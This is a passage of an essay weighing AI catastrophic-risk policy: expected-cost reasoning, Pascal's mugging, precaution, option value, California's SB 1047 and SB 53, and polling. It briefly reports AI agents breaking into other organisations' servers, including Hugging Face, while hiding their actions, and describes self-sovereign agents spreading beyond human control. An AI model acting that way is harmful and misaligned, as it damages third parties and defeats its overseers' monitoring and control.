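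The calculation depends on the assumption that superintelligence would quickly end most deaths. It also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but very little from a delay, so counting them can make even a long delay worthwhile. Averages are also a strange guide here. At a 97 per cent risk, everyone would very probably die at once, and the average lifespan rises only because of a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for many centuries.

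Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom said in a discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong that he would not endorse its focus on existing people as his overall view. The paper also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

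### Pascal's mugging

If L is large enough, comparing expected costs seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Bostrom illustrated this in a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger can still make the expected gain exceed the value of the wallet by promising enough quadrillions of happy days, and could promise more if Pascal put the chance lower.

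Concern about AI rests on a probability of several per cent, which is far higher than Pascal's, though some people dismiss it as a trick of this kind. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety typically put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Even if these estimates are far too high, governments routinely act on much smaller risks. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10. The cheap remedy also passes its test when the loss is finite and leaves out the trillions of people who might live in the future.

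The decision to act should depend on the chance that the remedy prevents a catastrophe. A cheap remedy that removes a tenth of a 5 per cent risk has a 1-in-200 chance of doing so. One researcher or donor might have a chance of less than one in a billion, which looks more like Pascal's mugging. A commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* replies that many such contributions can add up to a large effect, which would be lost if everyone refused to contribute because their own chance was tiny. Votes similarly decide an election together, even though a single vote almost never does.

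One proposed defence against the mugger is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. It is hard to say where the cut-off should be, and someone could divide a serious danger into many small ones that each fall below it.

Pascal's mugging becomes a real problem when people multiply a tiny probability by the value of humanity's whole future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a free pint of beer. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because any everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's future. A campaigner who defended an expensive AI policy with this kind of argument would deserve the same suspicion.

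### The precautionary principle

Some people would rather not calculate when the worst outcome is terrible. Under the mild form of the precautionary principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off affordable protection. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies this to serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people who accept the inequality would object, since the inequality also supports affordable protection against uncertain dangers.

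The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence takes a similar approach when it calls for a scientific consensus on safety before anyone develops superintelligence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice one danger and overlook the other.

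A ban on AI might prevent a takeover, but it also carries dangers that are easily overlooked. It might leave the technology to a more reckless government or delay a cure for cancer. Supporters of the strong precautionary principle can reply that these harms are not equal, because humanity could recover from a delayed cure but not from extinction. That is a good reason to give extinction much more weight, but it doesn't help in choosing between two policies that each carry some risk of extinction.

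In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities, provided that the burden of doing so is not too great. Loss of control over AI may well be such a case. Whether a particular remedy is justified depends on how great a burden it imposes and on whether its own worst case is just as bad.

### What people can learn by waiting

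When a mistake is permanent, it can be worth paying to keep a choice open while more evidence comes in. Economists call this option value. Suppose a new technology would be worth 100 units if it is safe and would cost 1,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Going ahead now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Waiting a year costs 5 units. If the wait reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, society can abandon it in the bad case, and waiting is worth

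0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90

If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth only 40, less than going ahead. With a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, waiting for a certain answer is worth 94.5, the same as going ahead.

Both sides can therefore appeal to option value. People who want a slowdown point out that nobody can undo an extinction, or recall a model once its weights are public. Their opponents reply that a lost lead in AI may also be impossible to regain, and that agencies tend to outlive the reasons for creating them. They add that the best way to learn about AI is to build and use it.

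*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model of a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but cannot scale back down. The company also bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the safest policy in the worst case is a limit on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This works even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned. If the company goes slower than the limit, it is probably worried about bad news, and society has at least as much reason to worry.

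Their result supports a flexible speed limit over both a fixed ban and no rule, but it does not determine how strict the limit should be. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' servers. These incidents were also a way of learning by doing, but other organisations bore the harm.

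### How much proof to demand

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers called for "evidence-based AI policy". They thought governments understood the risks of AI too poorly to regulate them well, and wanted more research, more transparency from developers and better ways to detect harm. They also proposed deciding in advance which findings should lead to which policies. Demanding evidence protects people from useless or harmful rules, and a government that acts on every alarming theory will soon lose the public's trust.

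In their reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also asked for more evidence, and benefited from the delay. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof depends partly on those companies to supply it.

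The history of tobacco shows that some demands for proof are insincere, but others may be sincere. How much evidence to require also depends on the remedy. In the worked example, the cheap remedy needs only evidence that the risk exceeds 0.1 per cent, while the costly one needs evidence that the risk exceeds 3 per cent and confidence that the remedy will not add more danger than expected. A legislator can therefore consistently support incident reports on the present evidence and ask for much more evidence before voting for a ban.

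Whether to act also depends on the kind of evidence available. Engineers do not wait for a bridge to collapse before accepting a calculation that it will. The theory behind predictions about AI is weaker, so tests and incidents should count for more. But nobody could observe human extinction in time to prevent it, so rejecting all indirect evidence would in effect mean never acting.

The two groups are closer on immediate policy than their disagreement suggests. Casper and his colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that developers document their systems and report incidents. Bommasani and his colleagues also want more transparency. Demanding proof of harm before adopting such rules would be circular, because without them the proof may never reach the public.

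## Why a credible concern does not settle which policy is right

California has tried twice to regulate catastrophic AI risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although he agreed that the danger called for action. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law with much the same aim. Many people on both sides of the dispute over SB 1047 took the concern seriously and disagreed only about the bill.

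### The missing premises

An argument that goes straight from "the danger is real" to "adopt this policy" leaves out at least five premises:

1. The policy would reduce the danger.
2. Somebody could enforce it.
3. Its side effects would be smaller than its benefit.
4. No better option is available.
5. People can trust the body in charge with the power it would get.

Suppose a policy requires developers to get a licence before they train a very large model. It would reduce the danger only if the large models are the dangerous ones and the licensing tests can identify them. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find out who is training what, including developers who move abroad. The policy might also slow medical research and reduce the number of small competitors. Outside audits might catch most of the same faults for less money. Officials might favour their allies, or come to depend on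 the expertise of the companies they license.

The expected-cost test, (p × r − s) × L > C, covers only part of this list. It compares one policy with doing nothing, so a policy can pass even when a better one is available. It also requires an estimate of the policy's practical effects, which depend on who runs it.

Someone who is certain of the danger might be 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises. If the premises were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That is a reason to avoid overconfidence, but not a reason to do nothing. A cheap policy that will probably fail can still be worth trying if success would prevent a great deal of harm. The case for doing nothing also depends on premises, such as that companies will be careful enough on their own, or that governments will still be able to act later.

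### Accepting a policy because the danger is grave

The argument that something must be done about a danger supports every policy equally. In the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, two senior civil servants mock politicians for reasoning this way: something must be done, this is something, therefore we must do it. A grave danger from AI could justify a law that forbids companies to publish their models, to keep the models from criminals, or a law that requires companies to publish them, so that no company has a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

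Some objections to a policy depend on how large the risk is. A policy that is too expensive when the risk is small can be worth its cost when the risk is large, so someone who becomes much more worried may have to stop objecting to the expense. But a policy that covers the wrong systems and removes none of the risk is not worth its cost, however large the risk is.

### Rejecting the danger because the policy is unwelcome

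People also make the opposite error, known as solution aversion, when they doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) suggested that this partly explains why American Republicans are more sceptical than Democrats about climate science.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy response. Some participants read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others read about a free-market policy, such as one that relied on innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement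 said, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

Campbell and Kay found a similar effect among liberals with violent home break-ins. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws than when it was to tighten them. So the tendency does not seem to be limited to one party.

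The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If the participants in the climate experiment were split evenly between the two parties and the two policies, 30 to 47 Republicans read about each policy. With 40 in each group, the margin of error on the 33-percentage-point gap would be about 20 points either way. The effect is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

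Trusting a warning less because of the policy attached to it may also be less irrational than it looks. A reader who thinks that supporters of carbon taxes exaggerate global warming has some reason to trust a forecast less when it comes with a proposal for a carbon tax. Similarly, a reader may reasonably discount a company's warning about AI when it appears beside a proposal that would benefit the company. The reader is mistaken only if they treat their dislike of the proposal as evidence about the danger itself.

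More recent work suggests that how a message presents climate change has modest effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The messages worked about equally well on both parties, which counts against theories that predict large gains from tailoring a message to one side's values. The study measured environmental attitudes in general, so it does not settle whether a disliked remedy makes people doubt a forecast. But it is a good reason to expect any such effect to be well below 33 points outside a small experiment.

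The closest test involving AI concerns its performance, not its dangers. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) ran two experiments in Germany. Participants had to draw the correct conclusion from simple statistics about how well an AI system allocated parking permits, drove cars or predicted which prisoners would reoffend. People's general feelings about AI substantially biased how they read the numbers in all three cases, while their opinions about regulating AI did so only in some. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, fondness for AI may distort judgement more than dislike of regulation does.

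Researchers could test whether solution aversion affects beliefs about AI risk. They could give all participants the same evidence about loss of control, randomly assign each to read a proposal for either a ban or voluntary outside testing, and ask how likely they think a catastrophe is. A large gap between the groups would mean that campaigners for a ban are making some people doubt the danger. People can also try a rough version on themselves by asking whether they would estimate the danger differently if the only proposed remedy were one they liked.

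In real debates, solution aversion is hard to recognise from the outside. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who dismissed action against discrimination by AI as "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". He may have disliked the solution, or he may have looked for the problem and not found it. Either way, a critic has to answer his claim with evidence of discrimination, because accusing him of motivated reasoning would not refute it.

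### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered some versions of these models that other developers had spent more than $10 million modifying. It was meant to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a weapon of mass destruction or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

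The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training began and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

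Legislators had already changed the bill considerably in response to critics. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, they removed a proposed regulatory agency and perjury charges for false statements. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. The bill had passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, and it passed the Assembly by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

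Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Opponents included Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later joined the call for evidence-based AI policy.

Several opponents said they accepted the concern. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, argued that the federal government should set such rules. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said that the bill "missed the mark". Such statements commit nobody to anything, so a better sign of sincerity is whether an opponent supports a later bill that removes the fault it objected to.

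### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. But the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) notes near the beginning that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had its economy in mind.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used "in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis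 of where AI was heading.

The complaint about the bill's treatment of high-risk environments assumes a particular kind of danger. It makes sense if harm comes from using AI in the wrong place, such as when a faulty system decides who gets hospital treatment. It makes much less sense if the danger is loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in an internal exercise, so a rule that applied only to high-risk uses might never have covered them.

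The table sorts some of the arguments that people made about SB 1047 by the question they address.

| Argument | Made by | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is an illusion | LeCun | The danger |
| The next generation of AI could pose severe risks | Hinton and Bengio | The danger |
| The bill would miss small but dangerous models | Newsom | Whether the bill would work |
| The bill ignores how people use a model | Newsom | Whether the bill would work, and partly the danger |
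| The bill would harm open models and university research | Li | Side effects |
| The bill would stifle innovation | CalChamber | Side effects |
| The federal government should act instead | OpenAI | Whether a better option exists |
| Without the bill, companies face no binding restrictions | Wiener | Whether a better option exists |
| The public supports the bill | Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor | Legitimacy |

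Most of these arguments don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI and Wiener, for example, were really disagreeing about how soon Congress would act. OpenAI was right that a national rule would be better than 50 state ones, since AI models are used across state borders. But Wiener had the stronger case on timing, because a better option counts only if somebody is likely to adopt it, and Congress had passed no such law when Newsom vetoed the bill.

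### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. The group's leaders were Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. They were unsure whether the most extreme warnings were right, but wrote that if so, inaction would have extremely serious consequences.

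The experts recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to evaluate models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. They summarised their approach as "trust but verify". They studied how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about the harm from smoking, and concluded that a government needs sources of information outside the industry. The recommended measures mostly produce evidence, so sceptics can support them too.

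Wiener turned many of the recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some technology trade associations opposed it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Only the largest developers must write, follow and publish one |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release it | No ban on release, but the largest developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments |
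| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but the largest developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million |

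For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty fell from $100 million to $1 million, so SB 53 is a much milder law. A company that publishes its plans and follows them can still build and release what it likes. This answers most of the objections about side effects, but it also means the law removes less of the danger.

SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's main objection. It still defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ operations used in training, and it adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. A small, specialised model could still be dangerous and fall outside the law. The experts had accepted computing power as an imperfect first filter, which may have persuaded him. The gap also matters less in a law about disclosure, because the public is less likely to mistake a published plan for a guarantee of safety. But Newsom signed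 a law with the main fault he had named a year before, so the burden on developers probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

### Dean Ball's three positions

Dean Ball, a writer and policy analyst who was an early critic of SB 1047, argued in February 2024 that the original bill would in effect outlaw new open models. A developer who publishes a model cannot control what strangers do with it, so it could not honestly promise that nobody would use it to cause great harm. Ball preferred to punish people for what they did with AI.

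In 2025 he worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and helped write its AI Action Plan. After he left, he praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint and their grasp of the technology. He has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In September 2026, Axios reported, he described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

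Ball's present fear of self-sovereign agents does not show that he was wrong about SB 1047, and it is not an admission that he was. He objected that developers of open models would have to answer for other people's conduct, and that objection is no stronger or weaker than it was in 2024. The duty to be able to shut models down would also have done little about the agents he now fears. It applied only to models under the developer's control, which would not include an agent running on computers it had rented for itself, though it might help to stop an agent before it got that far.

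If he thinks catastrophe is more likely than he did in 2024, he should accept greater burdens to prevent it, including some on open models. He could consistently say that SB 1047 was a bad bill and that California should have passed a better one sooner. His new job is a reason to be careful with his opinions on regulation, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but it has no bearing on whether the bill would have worked.

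### How SB 53 has worked so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its most visible result is paperwork from the largest developers. Anthropic, for example, released a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Outsiders can now compare a company's actions with its own documents.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were for models that could also act by themselves over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53.

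The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to their own promises, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A company can also legally weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, although the publicity is embarrassing. A law that set minimum standards would fix this weakness, but legislators would have to decide what the standards should be.

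The incidents of July 2026 were a harder test. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

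Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the economic damage was minimal, so only the rule on deception is likely to apply. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, but lawyers could dispute whether the exercise was designed to provoke such behaviour, and whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore not have required a report on one of the clearest warnings so far, because it mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt. Legislators could fix this by also requiring reports of any unauthorised intrusion into another organisation's computers.

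Even when a company must report an incident, the public may learn little. The reports are confidential, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but in September Ball told Axios that OpenAI, like some other companies, still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Until the first summary appears, it will be hard to tell whether developers are reporting what they should.

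SB 53 has not had the effects that opponents predicted for SB 1047, the stronger bill. The largest AI companies are still in California and keep releasing more capable models. This is good evidence that disclosure rules are not too burdensome, but almost no evidence of what liability and compulsory audits would have done.

### What the American public wants in 2026

Sixty-four per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent think the pace is about right and 8 per cent think it is too slow, according to an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

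CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in the same month, 68 per cent of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, and only 25 per cent opposed it. Common Dreams reports that even among Republicans, 63 per cent were in favour.

Differences in the alternatives offered explain much of the apparent contradiction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. The ban in these questions would stop systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

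| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A majority thus prefers a ban to nothing and prefers standards to a ban. An opponent of all regulation could cite the preference for standards as proof that voters reject a ban, and a campaigner for a ban could cite the preference for a ban over nothing as proof that they want one. The survey found the same pattern for data centres. Support for a local ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety standards and other protections.

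If the two polls measured the same population, at least 34 per cent of voters (68 + 66 − 100) would both support the Sanders–Casar bill and prefer standards to a ban. This estimate is rough because the polls used different samples and described different bans. The two views are consistent, since people polled about a single bill are comparing it with the present situation, which most of them dislike.

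The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. In the same June survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That is close to supporting a ban, yet only 21 per cent chose a ban over standards. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't shown a competing one, and many respondents may not think of a condition on future systems as a ban. The standards were also described as preventing bioweapons and loss of control, which assumes that they would work.

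Polls on SB 1047 varied even more. In 2024 a survey for the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, found that 77 per cent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce described new bureaucracy, fines for start-ups and lost jobs, and found 28 per cent in favour of the bill and 46 per cent against. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), by another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was right that voters support safety testing in principle. But few of them can have had a settled opinion about this particular bill.

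Polls differ on which age groups are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of development. The questions were different, so both results may be correct, but neither supports a simple claim that worry about AI rises or falls with age.

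### What a majority adds to a policy

Majority opinion among voters is weak evidence that the danger is real. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large group can be right much more often than its individual members. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. But if each has a 49 per cent chance, that falls to about 26 per cent. Most voters have no special knowledge of AI and get their information from the same news reports, so their judgments are not independent and not clearly better than chance on this question.

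Public opinion counts for much more on questions of value. A machine learning researcher does not know better than a truck driver how much risk people should accept for a cure for cancer or for cheaper goods, and both would bear the consequences. The philosopher David Estlund answers experts who think their knowledge entitles them to rule by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question applies to the heads of AI companies, whether they want to speed up AI development or slow it down.

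Elected governments have an answer to Estlund's question. When a legislature passes a law by the normal procedure, people who voted against it still have a reason to obey it, because they had a say and can try to change it. A poll gives a policy no such authority. Respondents do not have to weigh one law against another, hear the other side or live with the result. Newsom's veto was likewise legitimate, even if most Californians disagreed with it, because the state constitution gives the governor that power and voters can choose a different governor.

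A vote also cannot make every policy legitimate. A majority has no right to single out a company for punishment just for being unpopular. American voters cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would also die in a global catastrophe and miss the benefits of a technology that the United States prohibited. That is one reason to prefer an international agreement where one is possible.

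Public support can still make a policy work better. Companies find it harder to lobby against a popular rule, and the next government is less likely to repeal it. In the June survey, only 16 per cent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so this support may help decide whether laws like SB 53 survive.

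Voters want the government to control AI but distrust the politicians who would do it. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party would do better, Fortune reports. Publication duties and independent evaluators suit such voters better than a licensing agency, because they give whoever is in office less power to misuse.
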